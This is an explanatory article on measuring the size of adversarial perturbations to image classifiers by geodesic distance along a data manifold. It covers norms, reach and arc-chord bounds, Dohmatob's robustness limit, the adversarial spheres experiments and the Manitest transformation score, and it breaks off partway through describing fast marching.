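# Geodesic distance on a data manifold as a measure of the size of adversarial perturbations

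## Adversarial perturbations, data manifolds and distance along a curved surface

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that causes a classifier to assign it the wrong label. In the standard example, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers usually report the size of the change as a norm, a single number computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images. An alternative is geodesic distance on a data manifold, which is the length of the shortest path between the two images that stays on the surface where natural images lie. The two numbers can be nearly equal or very different, depending on the shape of that surface.

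NIST (2025) dates the earliest known attacks on classifiers to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to search for inputs that a model would misclassify. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network output a label of their choice, and norms have been part of the field since then.

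### Norms and budgets

An image with n pixel values is a list of n numbers, and so a point in a space of n dimensions, the ambient space. If x is the original and x′ the altered image, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, and its Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, and the straight-line distance, or chord distance, between the original and perturbed inputs when p = 2. As p grows, the largest single change increasingly determines the norm, and in the limit the L∞ norm equals the size of that change.

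The L1, L2 and L∞ norms can give very different impressions of the size of the same perturbation. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ norm is about 0.031 for an image of any size. The L2 norm rises from 1.7 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels to 12.2 for one of 224 by 224, and the L1 norm rises from 96 to about 4,700. *Security Matters*, a survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2018), gives this dependence on resolution as the reason experiments on images often use L∞.

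*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two ways to measure a classifier's robustness with a norm. In the first, an evaluator fixes a budget ε, allows the attacker any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, and reports how often the classifier still answers correctly. In the second, the evaluator looks for the nearest x′ that fools the classifier and reports its distance from x for each image. Neither procedure requires the distance to be a norm, so both can use geodesic distance instead.

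Some limit on the attacker is necessary because the correct label depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog has not fooled the classifier. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the community adopted a norm bound around the input as a proxy for visual similarity. A norm is convenient because it can be computed in one pass over the pixels and, as Li and colleagues point out, fits easily into an optimisation problem, which is what most attacks are. It is also exact. "At most 8/255 per pixel" means the same thing in every laboratory, so researchers can compare attacks and defences numerically. Human similarity judgements are neither convenient nor exact. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) starts from the premise that nobody can compute the true perceptual distance between images efficiently, and approximates it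 using the internal activations of a neural network.

Few researchers defended the norm as more than a convenience. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced one of the standard attacks, concedes that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and declines to say which is best. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary". In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) found that researchers still default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without investigating the choice, and often set ε arbitrarily after looking at a few altered images. When they varied p between 1 and 2 across several networks and four image datasets, values from 1.3 to 1.5, rather than the usual 1 or 2, gave the best compromise between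 changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

Another complaint is that a small norm bound excludes changes that preserve an image's content. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a pirate who restreams a boxing match past a copyright filter. Viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the pirate only needs to preserve the content and has no reason to keep the change small in any norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slight rotations and shifts, which people hardly notice, can also be large in pixel terms. Rando and colleagues treat robustness inside a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. That is a fair reason to keep using norms, but it doesn't show that they measure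 how far an image has moved among the images that can occur.

### The data manifold

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in an ambient space of more than 150,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space is an image of static, so picking points at random would not produce a recognisable photograph in any practical amount of time. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural inputs lie on or near a curved surface of far lower dimension, called the data manifold. In the usual mathematical form, given by Aamari, Berenfeld and Levrard (2022) in *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning*, the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension d inside a space of dimension D, where d is much smaller than D and counts the true degrees of freedom.

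The rotated copies of a photograph, one for each angle, are points in ambient space that together form a closed curve. The curve may pass through thousands of pixel dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone determines a position on it. Allowing horizontal and vertical shifts as well turns the curve into a three-dimensional surface. Natural photographs vary in many more ways, and researchers can only estimate their intrinsic dimension.

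Papers differ on whether the data lie on the surface or only close to it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) places the data exactly on a manifold inside pixel space, and contrasts this with the usual attacks, which search a norm ball without modeling that geometry. *GeoDetect* (2026) assumes only that clean data lie within some small distance α of a manifold, though it works with the vectors that a vision-language model computes from images rather than with pixels. The weaker assumption is more plausible for photographs, which contain camera noise. However, a path along the surface needs endpoints on the surface, and under this assumption even an unaltered photograph may lie slightly off it.

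At any point of the manifold, tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions are at right angles to it. *Riemannian Metric Learning*, a review by Gruffaz and Sassen (2025), defines tangent directions as the velocities that a smooth curve in the surface can have as it passes through the point. They form a flat space of dimension d, which leaves D − d independent normal directions in the ambient space. Every perturbation is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and by Pythagoras the squared L2 norms of the parts add up to the squared L2 norm of the whole. Normal directions vastly outnumber tangent ones. If d were 50 and D were 150,528, a perturbation in a random direction would have on average 0.03 per cent of its squared length in tangent directions. Attackers do not choose directions at random, but most of the directions open to them in a norm ball around an image are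 almost entirely normal.

### Length along a surface

The length of a path on a curved surface is found by adding up the lengths of short steps along it. A Riemannian metric defines the length of each step. In coordinates, the metric is a symmetric positive-definite matrix G(p) that varies smoothly with the position p, and a small step v from p has length √(vᵀ G(p) v). If G is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Pythagorean length. If G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, a step along the first coordinate has twice its ordinary length.

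A path γ starts at x when t = 0 and arrives at x′ when t = 1, with velocity γ′(t) on the way. Its length is the integral of the step lengths:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

L does not depend on how fast we move along the path. The geodesic distance between x and x′ is the smallest L (strictly, the greatest lower bound) over all paths on the manifold that join them. Gruffaz and Sassen note that when the space is flat and G is the same everywhere, the shortest paths are straight lines, so the L2 norm is itself a geodesic distance if we assume that the data fill the whole ambient space.

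The simplest metric on a data manifold is the inherited one, which gives each step along the surface its L2 length in pixel space. Geodesic distance is then at least the chord distance, because the straight segment is the shortest path between two points and may leave the surface. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) restates an old result of Menger's that if a path of finite length joins two points in a closed set, then a shortest path exists. If no such path joins them, the distance is infinite by convention. If the images of two classes lie on separate pieces of the manifold, no finite geodesic budget would let an attacker move from one to the other, however small the L2 distance between them.

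A circle of radius 1 in the plane is a one-dimensional example. The position at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). Moving at angular speed θ′ gives the velocity (−sin θ, cos θ) θ′, whose length is |θ′|, so integrating it gives the angle travelled, in radians. Two points 180 degrees apart have a geodesic distance of π, or about 3.14, and a chord distance of 2. At 90 degrees the distances are 1.571 and 1.414, and at 10 degrees they are 0.1745 and 0.1743. The chord between opposite points runs through the centre of the circle, where there are no data. Similarly, the midpoint of the straight line between a photograph and a shifted copy of it is a double exposure.

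### Reach and the arc-chord bound

How much geodesic and Euclidean distance can differ depends on the manifold's reach, written τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. Aamari and colleagues define it as the smallest distance from the manifold to its medial axis, the set of points in ambient space that have two or more nearest points on the manifold. For a circle of radius 1, the medial axis is the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle, so τ = 1.

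A smooth closed surface can have a small reach because it bends sharply somewhere, in which case τ is the radius of its tightest bend. Its reach can also be small because two stretches that are far apart along the surface come close together in ambient space, in which case τ is half the gap. For example, if a running track has two straights 10 units long and 2 units apart, joined by semicircles of radius 1, the midpoints of the straights are 2 units apart in a straight line and 13.14 units apart along the track.

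For points closer together than the gap, nothing of the kind can happen. If the chord c between two points of the manifold is shorter than 2τ, their geodesic distance d under the inherited metric obeys

d ≤ 2τ arcsin(c / 2τ)

The right-hand side is the length of the shorter arc between two points a straight-line distance c apart on a circle of radius τ. The bound cannot be improved, because the circle attains it. Aamari and colleagues cite a theorem that the reach is the largest τ for which the inequality holds. Statisticians use the inequality to bound distances along an unseen surface from straight-line distances, which they can observe. For example, Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière (2026) use it in *Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* when they join nearby samples into a graph.

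For short chords, arcsin(u) ≈ u + u³/6. With u = c/(2τ), the bound is approximately c + c³/(24τ²), which exceeds the chord length by a fraction of c²/(24τ²). The exact values for τ = 1 are as follows.

| Chord distance c | Largest possible geodesic distance | Excess over the chord |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10004 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.696 | 13% |
| approaching 2 | approaching 3.14 | approaching 57% |

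These are worst cases, and the excess is zero on a flat stretch of the manifold. The inequality can also be rearranged to give a lower bound on the L2 distance c in terms of the geodesic distance d. *Local criteria for triangulation of manifolds* (2018) gives this bound as c ≥ 2τ sin(d / 2τ), valid for d up to πτ. With τ = 1, a perturbation that covers a geodesic distance of 0.1 has an L2 size of at least 0.09996.

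A small on-manifold perturbation is also almost entirely tangent to the manifold. By a lemma in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020), a point of the manifold at chord length c from x lies within c²/(2τ) of the tangent space at x. With τ = 1 and c = 0.1, this bound is 0.005, a twentieth of the chord length.

When two points on the manifold are much closer together than the reach, their geodesic distance under the inherited metric is almost the same as their L2 distance, so computing it is wasted effort. The L2 distance must be about half the reach before the two differ by one per cent. At small scales, a geodesic budget still differs from an L2 budget because it allows only points on the manifold, and nearly all of the L2 ball lies off it.

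The geodesic length itself matters where the manifold bends sharply or folds back close to itself, where the change is large compared with the reach, or where someone chooses a different metric. If G is 100 times the identity in some region, lengths there are multiplied by ten, so two points 0.1 apart in pixel space can be 1 apart in geodesic distance. *Estimation of Conformal Metrics* (2026) studies metrics of this type, which stretch all directions equally by a factor that varies from place to place. It extends reach to these metrics by taking the smallest reach of any shortest path under the new metric. The arc-chord bound still holds, but it limits the path's length in pixel space, and the length of the same path under the new metric can be many times larger or smaller.

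## Defining robustness by distance along the manifold

In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2019) precisely defined geodesic versions of both robustness measures (the fixed budget and the distance to the nearest error) and proved a limit on how robust an imperfect classifier can be by these measures.

### The geodesic threat model

Let x be an input on the manifold with true class k, and let h be a classifier. The geodesic ball of radius ε around x contains every point of the manifold that lies within geodesic distance ε of x:

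Ball(x; ε) = { x′ on the manifold : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The geodesic threat model lets an attacker replace x with any point in this ball. The attack succeeds if h gives the new point a label other than k. Robust accuracy on class k at tolerance ε is the probability that a random input X from the class has no such point in its ball:

acc_ε(h|k) = P( h(x′) = k for every x′ in Ball(X; ε) )

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows.

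The other measure is the mean distance to the error set B, which contains every point of the manifold that h assigns to a class other than k. It is the average of d(X, B) over inputs from class k, where an input that h already misclassifies counts as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so very different curves can have the same mean distance. For example, a classifier that resists every attack up to 0.2 and none beyond has a mean distance of 0.2. So does a classifier that misclassifies half its inputs without any attack and resists attacks only up to 0.4 on the rest.

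These definitions compare the classifier's answer on the altered image with the label of the original. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two alternatives in use. One compares that answer with the classifier's answer on the original image, and the other compares it with the true label of the altered image. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original image and the change is too small to alter the true label. A limit on geodesic distance does not guarantee that the true label stays the same, since a path along the manifold may lead from one class into another.

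### One manifold for all the data or one for each class

If all natural images lie on a single connected manifold, an attacker with a large enough budget can move from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog. The definition above then counts the classifier's correct answer, "dog", as a failure. Dohmatob avoids this by giving each class its own manifold, made up of the inputs that can occur with that label. If the classes do not overlap, every point the attacker can reach has true label k, and any other answer is a real error.

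The geodesic distance between separate class manifolds is infinite by convention. Dohmatob also treats inputs with different labels as infinitely far apart in a version of the theorem for shifts of the whole data distribution. This convention is convenient, but it doesn't reflect how close the classes are in pixel space.

Geodesic distance can hide how close two classes are in L2 distance. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a synthetic dataset to distinguish two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Every point on the inner sphere is an L2 distance of 0.3 from a point on the outer sphere, but the geodesic distance between them is infinite because no path along the data connects the spheres. A classifier that labels both spheres perfectly therefore has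 no errors at any geodesic distance, even though moving any inner point outward by 0.3 correctly changes its label.

The mean distance can also be infinite. This happens when h makes no errors on class k, because the error set is then empty. It also happens when the class has two separate pieces and all the errors are on one of them, however close those errors are to the inputs on that piece. Robust accuracy is always finite, so it is safer to report when the manifold may be disconnected.

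An evaluator who uses a single manifold for all classes needs a separate way to tell where the true label changes. If each class has its own manifold, the manifold determines the label, but each manifold must be learned from fewer samples. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) models each class with its own generator, partly because an earlier bound for a single smooth generator required the classes to lie close together in the generator's input space.

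### What an L2 certificate implies

A certificate of L2 radius r at x is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every point within L2 distance r of x. Under the inherited metric, the chord between two points of the manifold is never longer than the path along it, so any x′ in the geodesic ball of radius r satisfies

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ d(x, x′) ≤ r

The certificate therefore covers the whole geodesic ball of radius r, and using it doesn't require knowing the shape of the manifold. An L∞ certificate also covers the geodesic ball of the same radius, because the largest change to any pixel value never exceeds the L2 norm of the perturbation. However, a certificate of 8/255 per pixel guarantees a geodesic radius of only 0.031.

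The radius has to be rescaled under another metric. If every step is at least m times as long as its L2 length, an L2 certificate of radius r covers a geodesic radius of mr. A metric that shortens some steps to half their L2 length, and none to less, would halve the certified radius.

The converse fails for two reasons. A geodesic certificate covers only points on the manifold, so an attacker who leaves the manifold may succeed at any L2 distance. The certificate can also exclude points on the manifold that are close in L2 distance. On the running track with straights 2 units apart, a geodesic certificate of radius 5 at the midpoint of one straight does not cover the midpoint of the other, which is 13.14 units away along the track.

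The manifold's reach τ gives a partial converse. By the arc-chord bound, a geodesic certificate of radius r < πτ covers every point on the manifold within L2 distance 2τ sin(r / 2τ) of the input, but it does not cover points off the manifold. With τ = 1 and r = 1, this distance is 0.959.

A proof that a classifier is vulnerable to geodesic perturbations also applies to L2 perturbations of the same size. An error at geodesic distance ε is at most ε away in L2 distance, so robust accuracy against L2 attacks is never higher than robust accuracy against geodesic attacks with the same budget.

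### A limit for imperfect classifiers

Dohmatob's theorem applies to a class distribution μ that satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This inequality compares μ with any other distribution ν on the same manifold (strictly, any ν that gives no probability to sets that μ never hits):

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √( 2 KL(ν‖μ) )

W₂ is a transport distance, the smallest root-mean-square geodesic distance that probability mass must move to turn μ into ν. KL is the relative entropy, which grows as ν puts more probability on inputs that are rare under μ. If ν is μ restricted to a subset of probability q, then KL is log(1/q), using natural logarithms. The inequality therefore means that even a rare subset of the class cannot lie very far from the rest. For a normal distribution, σ can be the largest standard deviation in any direction, and Dohmatob interprets σ in general as the natural noise level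 of the class.

The next step is Marton's blow-up lemma, which turns this condition into a statement about neighbourhoods. Let err be the classifier's ordinary error rate on the class, so that the error set B has probability err. The inputs that survive every attack of size ε are those more than ε from B, and their probability is acc_ε. Now restrict μ to B, and separately to the survivors. Sand moving from one of these heaps to the other travels at least ε, so W₂ between them is at least ε. Going by way of μ can't be shorter, by the triangle inequality, and applying the transportation-cost inequality to each leg gives

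ε ≤ σ√(2 log(1/err)) + σ√(2 log(1/acc_ε))

The first term on the right is the critical size, which we can call ε*. Solving for robust accuracy gives, for any ε ≥ ε*,

acc_ε ≤ exp( −(ε − ε*)² / 2σ² ), where ε* = σ√(2 log(1/err))

At the critical size the bound is 1, so it does not limit accuracy on attacked inputs. At twice the critical size it equals err, so a classifier that is wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs is right on at most 1 per cent of attacked ones. The argument does not depend on the classifier's architecture or the shape of its error set.

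The bound on the mean distance follows by integrating robust accuracy over ε. Up to ε*, robust accuracy is at most 1, which contributes at most ε*. Beyond ε*, the integral of the exponential is half the area under a bell curve, σ√(2π)/2, which is the same as σ√(π/2). Hence

mean distance ≤ σ( √(2 log(1/err)) + √(π/2) )

Dohmatob prints the theorem with √(log(1/err)) here, omitting the 2 that appears in both his summary of results and his treatment of spheres. The 2 is necessary. For a normal distribution on a line with σ = 1, and a classifier that errs only above 5.998, which happens once in a billion draws, the mean distance to an error is about 6.00. The printed formula would limit this distance to 5.81, while the corrected formula limits it to 7.69.

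| Ordinary error rate | Critical size, in units of σ | Bound on mean distance, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.15 | 3.40 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 0.1% | 3.72 | 4.97 |
| 0.0001% | 5.26 | 6.51 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million raises the critical size by only 73 per cent. If the classifier makes no errors, the critical size is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

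### The sphere

Whether a few multiples of σ is a short distance depends on the manifold. For a uniform distribution on a closed manifold, Dohmatob derives σ from the manifold's Ricci curvature, which measures how strongly neighbouring shortest paths bend towards each other. If the curvature is at least R > 0 everywhere, we can take σ = 1/√R. A sphere of dimension p and radius r has curvature (p − 1)/r², so σ = r/√(p − 1).

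For radius 1 and dimension 500, σ is 0.0448. A classifier with a 1 per cent error rate therefore has a mean geodesic distance to an error of at most 0.0448 × 4.29, or about 0.19. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 apart, and opposite points are 3.14 apart. If perturbations can be as large as 0.27, twice the critical size, at most 1 per cent of inputs remain correctly classified under all of them. An arc of 0.19 is 0.15 per cent longer than its chord, so the geodesic and L2 limits are practically the same.

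Gilmer and colleagues had already proved a tighter limit for this shape. By a known isoperimetric inequality, a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, keeps the rest of the sphere as far away as possible for an error set of a given probability. In high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1 per cent of the area extends almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues approximate the largest possible mean distance by Φ⁻¹(1 − err)/√n, where n is the number of coordinates and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500 and 1 per cent error this is 0.104, a little over half of what the transport argument gives. The transport limit is weaker because its theorem also covers many other distributions.

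They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. To look for errors on the manifold, they changed an input step by step in the direction that increased the network's loss, rescaling it to its original length after each step. This kept it on the same sphere, so its true label could not change. The search found errors at a mean L2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

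A distance of 0.18 does not mean the network is unusually bad. By the cap formula, even a network with an error rate of one in ten million could have a mean distance of at most about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 networks of three architectures, trained on different amounts of data, and found that each network's mean distance was close to the largest possible for its error rate.

Perfect classifiers are possible here too. A simpler network that squares its hidden units has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, so the experimenters could check algebraically whether it made errors anywhere on the spheres. It made none when trained on the full supply of training data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary crossed the spheres along most of the 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed.

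All of this depends on high intrinsic dimension. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1, like the closed curve formed by rotated copies of a photograph, and all the errors lie in one arc covering 1 per cent of it. The mean distance to an error is then 1.54, about half the distance between opposite points. Adding pixels doesn't change this distance, because σ depends on the manifold and the distribution along it. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, the theorem's limit at 1 per cent error is 4.29, which is more than the largest possible distance on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Their search stopped finding errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

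### Whether image classes meet the condition

Real classifiers are imperfect, so in practice the theorem depends on whether image classes satisfy the transportation-cost inequality with a small σ. Dohmatob lists several sufficient conditions besides positive curvature. One is that a generator turns normally distributed noise into images without stretching distances by more than a factor L, which makes σ for the images L times σ for the noise. Another allows the density to differ from a suitable one by a bounded factor, but makes σ larger.

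A class with two disconnected pieces can't satisfy the inequality under geodesic distance. Restricting μ to one piece gives a finite relative entropy, but the probability mass on the other piece would have to travel infinitely far. For the same reason, the theorem needs one manifold per class whenever the classes are separate. If handwritten sevens with and without a crossbar formed separate pieces, we would have to treat them as two classes to apply the theorem.

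Dohmatob's experiments did not test the geodesic theorem, because they limited the attacker by L∞ distance. He attacked one network trained on simulated normally distributed data and another trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In both cases, accuracy fell slowly as the limit increased, then dropped suddenly to chance. He takes this as a hint that MNIST may be concentrated too, but says a more extensive study is needed. He did not estimate σ for the digits, and the drop could have other causes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, points out that MNIST might not satisfy the inequality.

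The L∞ formula behind those experiments also rests on a false assumption. It divides the critical size by √p for data with p pixel values, which assumes that every perturbation of L2 size up to ε√p has L∞ size of at most ε. A perturbation of L2 size ε√p could instead change a single pixel by ε√p. Suppose 784 pixel values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs only when the first exceeds its mean by at least 2.33σ, which gives a 1 per cent error rate. The formula implies that allowing changes of up to 0.22σ per pixel leaves at most 1 per cent of inputs safe, but about 98 per cent are safe. The formula can still describe classifiers that add up weak evidence from many pixels, as the network on the simulated data presumably did. The geodesic theorem does not depend on this assumption.

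Measurements on real images suggest that concentration under the usual norms explains only part of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set for MNIST that contained 1 per cent of the images and lay at a mean L2 distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the mean distance from the data to the network's errors was 1.3. So a classifier with about the same accuracy could in principle be several times more robust.

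Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made this kind of search systematic. They used a general inequality which states that, if a classifier has error rate α, the share of inputs vulnerable at budget ε is at least the probability of the smallest ε-neighbourhood of any set with probability α. They searched for the set that expands least, using samples from standard image benchmarks. In most settings, the limit they estimated on robustness was far from the robustness of the best trained models. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) made the estimates more accurate, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) summarises the evidence as showing that concentration explains only a small part of existing image classifiers' vulnerability. The inequality holds for any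 distance, including geodesic distance, but Mahloujifar and colleagues applied it to L2 and L∞.

Other researchers study how much of the ambient space a class fills. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can be robust to L2 perturbations only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the ambient dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by fitting boxes around image classes at several resolutions. They wrote the volume of each box as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values, and found that the average λ for photographs of vegetable seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values like these, an earlier theorem that predicts adversarial examples for data spread through the pixel cube gives a probability below zero, which makes it uninformative.

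That result does not settle the geodesic question. The unit sphere has zero volume in its ambient space, so it is as localised as a class can be, yet both sphere theorems still apply to it. Dohmatob's theorem depends on how the class spreads along its own manifold, which a box in pixel space can't show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also leaves open whether real data have enough low-dimensional structure to escape the sphere bound.

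In the same experiments, attacks became easier as resolution rose, even though the classes became more localised. For one undefended classifier on the seed images, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The corresponding L2 norm rose from about 0.15 to 0.29 because there were 39 times as many pixel values. Distances between whole images grow about sixfold over that range, so the perturbation shrank relative to them. Geodesic distance under the inherited metric grows with resolution in the same way, so comparing it across image sizes requires the same correction.

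Two papers from October 2026 extend the theory without changing this position. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that a robust classifier's decision regions need to move from those of the most accurate classifier by at most order √ε, or order ε when the most accurate classifier's boundary is regular enough. This limits what flexible classifiers must give up for robustness, but the result is for attackers whose perturbations are bounded in norm.

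Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, comes closer to the geodesic setting. He places the data on a manifold, which may belong to a single class, and assigns each point the smallest perturbation budget that brings it to the decision boundary. He studies how the vulnerable share of the data grows as the budget rises by a small amount t. The increase is proportional to t where the vulnerable region already has an ordinary edge, but follows a higher power of t where new vulnerability spreads from a smaller set, such as a curve on a three-dimensional manifold. The exponents depend on regularity assumptions that Huang does not test on data.

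Huang usually measures the attacker's budget with a norm in ambient space, and the attacker's path may leave the manifold. The theory permits other measures of size, but they must be finite between any two points of the ambient space. This excludes geodesic distance when the classes lie on separate manifolds, because the distance between those manifolds is infinite. Huang cites Dohmatob's theorem as related work but does not sharpen its bound or check its condition on images. For photographs, σ under geodesic distance is still unknown, so nobody can yet calculate the theorem's bound for them.

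## Measuring the distance when the manifold is known: rotated, shifted and scaled images

Nobody can write down the manifold of all photographs, but we can describe a small part of it exactly. A transformation manifold is the set of all versions of one image that a family of transformations produces. For example, the rotated copies of a photograph form a closed curve. Families with more parameters normally give manifolds of higher dimension. Similarity transformations (two shifts, a rotation and a change of scale) give four dimensions, and affine transformations, which add shear and a second, independent scaling, give six. We can generate any point on a transformation manifold by transforming the image, so we don't need to learn the manifold from samples.

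Each image has its own transformation manifold, so distance along it compares an image only with transformed copies of itself. If all those copies count as natural images, the transformation manifold lies inside the data manifold. Under the inherited metric, the distance between two copies along the transformation manifold is then an upper bound on their distance along the data manifold, which may contain shorter paths.

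### Displaced shapes

Suppose a white bar, 4 pixels wide and 10 high, sits on a black background, with white equal to 1 and black to 0. If we shift it sideways by n pixels, up to 4, then 10n pixels turn black on one side and 10n turn white on the other. The L2 size of the change is √(20n), which is 4.5 for one pixel and 8.9 for four. After four pixels the new bar no longer overlaps the old one, and the L2 size stays at 8.9 however much further the bar moves. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) makes the same point about a disc of radius R. The L2 distance between two positions of the disc depends only on their overlap, so it stops growing once the centres are 2R apart.

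Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, use a similar example to argue against measuring transformations by L2 distance. They compare a shape with two transformed copies, one shifted slightly and the other rotated and shifted a long way. Neither copy overlaps the original, so both are equally far from it in L2 distance. A classifier that still recognises the second copy is robust to a larger transformation and should get a higher score.

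Path length distinguishes the two shifts. Each time the bar slides by one pixel, 20 pixel values change by 1, so the step has length √20, or 4.47. The path length is 17.9 for a shift of 4 pixels and 44.7 for a shift of 10 pixels, although the chord is 8.9 in both cases.

### The metric and the score

Write θ = (θ₁, …, θₚ) for the parameters of a transformation and I_θ for the transformed image. The derivative ∂I_θ/∂θᵢ is itself an image, which records how fast each pixel value changes as parameter i increases. Let J be the matrix that has these p derivative images as its columns. A small parameter step v changes the image by about Jv, and the L2 length of that change is √(vᵀJᵀJv). The Riemannian metric on the parameters is therefore

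G(θ) = JᵀJ

The entry of G in row i and column j is the inner product of derivative images i and j. For rotations alone, G is a single number, the squared L2 norm of the derivative with respect to the angle. G is a pullback metric, which means it measures a step in parameter space by the length of the corresponding step in pixel space. This makes degrees of rotation comparable with pixels of shift, because G measures both by how much they change the image.

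If we only shift the shape, keep it inside the frame and ignore interpolation, G is the same everywhere, because moving a shifted copy changes the image by the same amount as moving the original. The shortest path is then a straight line in the parameters. *DIMAL* (2017), a paper on manifold learning, uses another family of images with this property, pictures of a wavy horizon, as a test case because the true geodesic distances are known. Once we allow scaling, G varies, because a smaller copy of the bar has shorter edges and so changes fewer pixels when it moves.

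Fawzi and Frossard define a classifier's score on an image as the smallest geodesic distance to a transformed copy that gets a different label, divided by the norm of the image:

Δ(I; f) = min { d(e, τ) / ‖I‖₂ : f(I_τ) ≠ f(I) }

Here e is the identity transformation, f is the classifier, and d is the geodesic distance under G. The classifier's overall score is the average over many images. Because we divide by the norm, doubling the contrast of a white shape on black does not change the score. The norm of our bar is √40, or 6.32, so a score of 1.41 corresponds to sliding it sideways by two pixels.

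The score ignores the true label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have an infinite score, and one that labels an upside-down 6 as a 9 would get a lower score for doing so. The score should therefore be reported with the classifier's accuracy, and the transformations should be limited in size.

### Tangent distance

Derivative images were in use long before this. In the 1990s Simard and colleagues introduced tangent distance, which replaces the transformation manifold near an image p with the flat tangent space at p. The distance from another image q to that space is

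min over v of ‖q − p − Jv‖₂

which is an ordinary least-squares problem. Handwriting recognition systems used it to decide whether q might be a slightly rotated or shifted version of p.

Tangent distance measures how far q is from the manifold, whereas the Manitest score measures how far an image has moved along it. Tangent distance also relies on a flat approximation to the manifold that works only near p. In *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance*, Vural and Frossard (2014) analyse the usual remedy for larger transformations, which is to match heavily blurred copies of the two images first and then refine the estimate on sharper ones. Blurring makes the manifold less curved, so the flat approximation holds over a wider range. However, they prove that it also amplifies the error caused by image noise, so an intermediate amount of blur is best.

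### Manitest: searching outward on a grid

Fawzi and Frossard's method lays a regular grid over the parameters and explores it outward from the identity in order of geodesic distance. Let u(τ) be the geodesic distance from the identity to τ. This function satisfies the eikonal equation,

√( ∇uᵀ G⁻¹ ∇u ) = 1, with u(e) = 0

which means that u rises by 1 for every unit of length travelled along a shortest path from the start. Fast marching is a numerical method for solving the equation on a grid. It starts with a value of 0 at the identity and infinity everywhere else. At each step it takes the unfinished node with the smallest value, makes that value final, and updates the node's neighbours.

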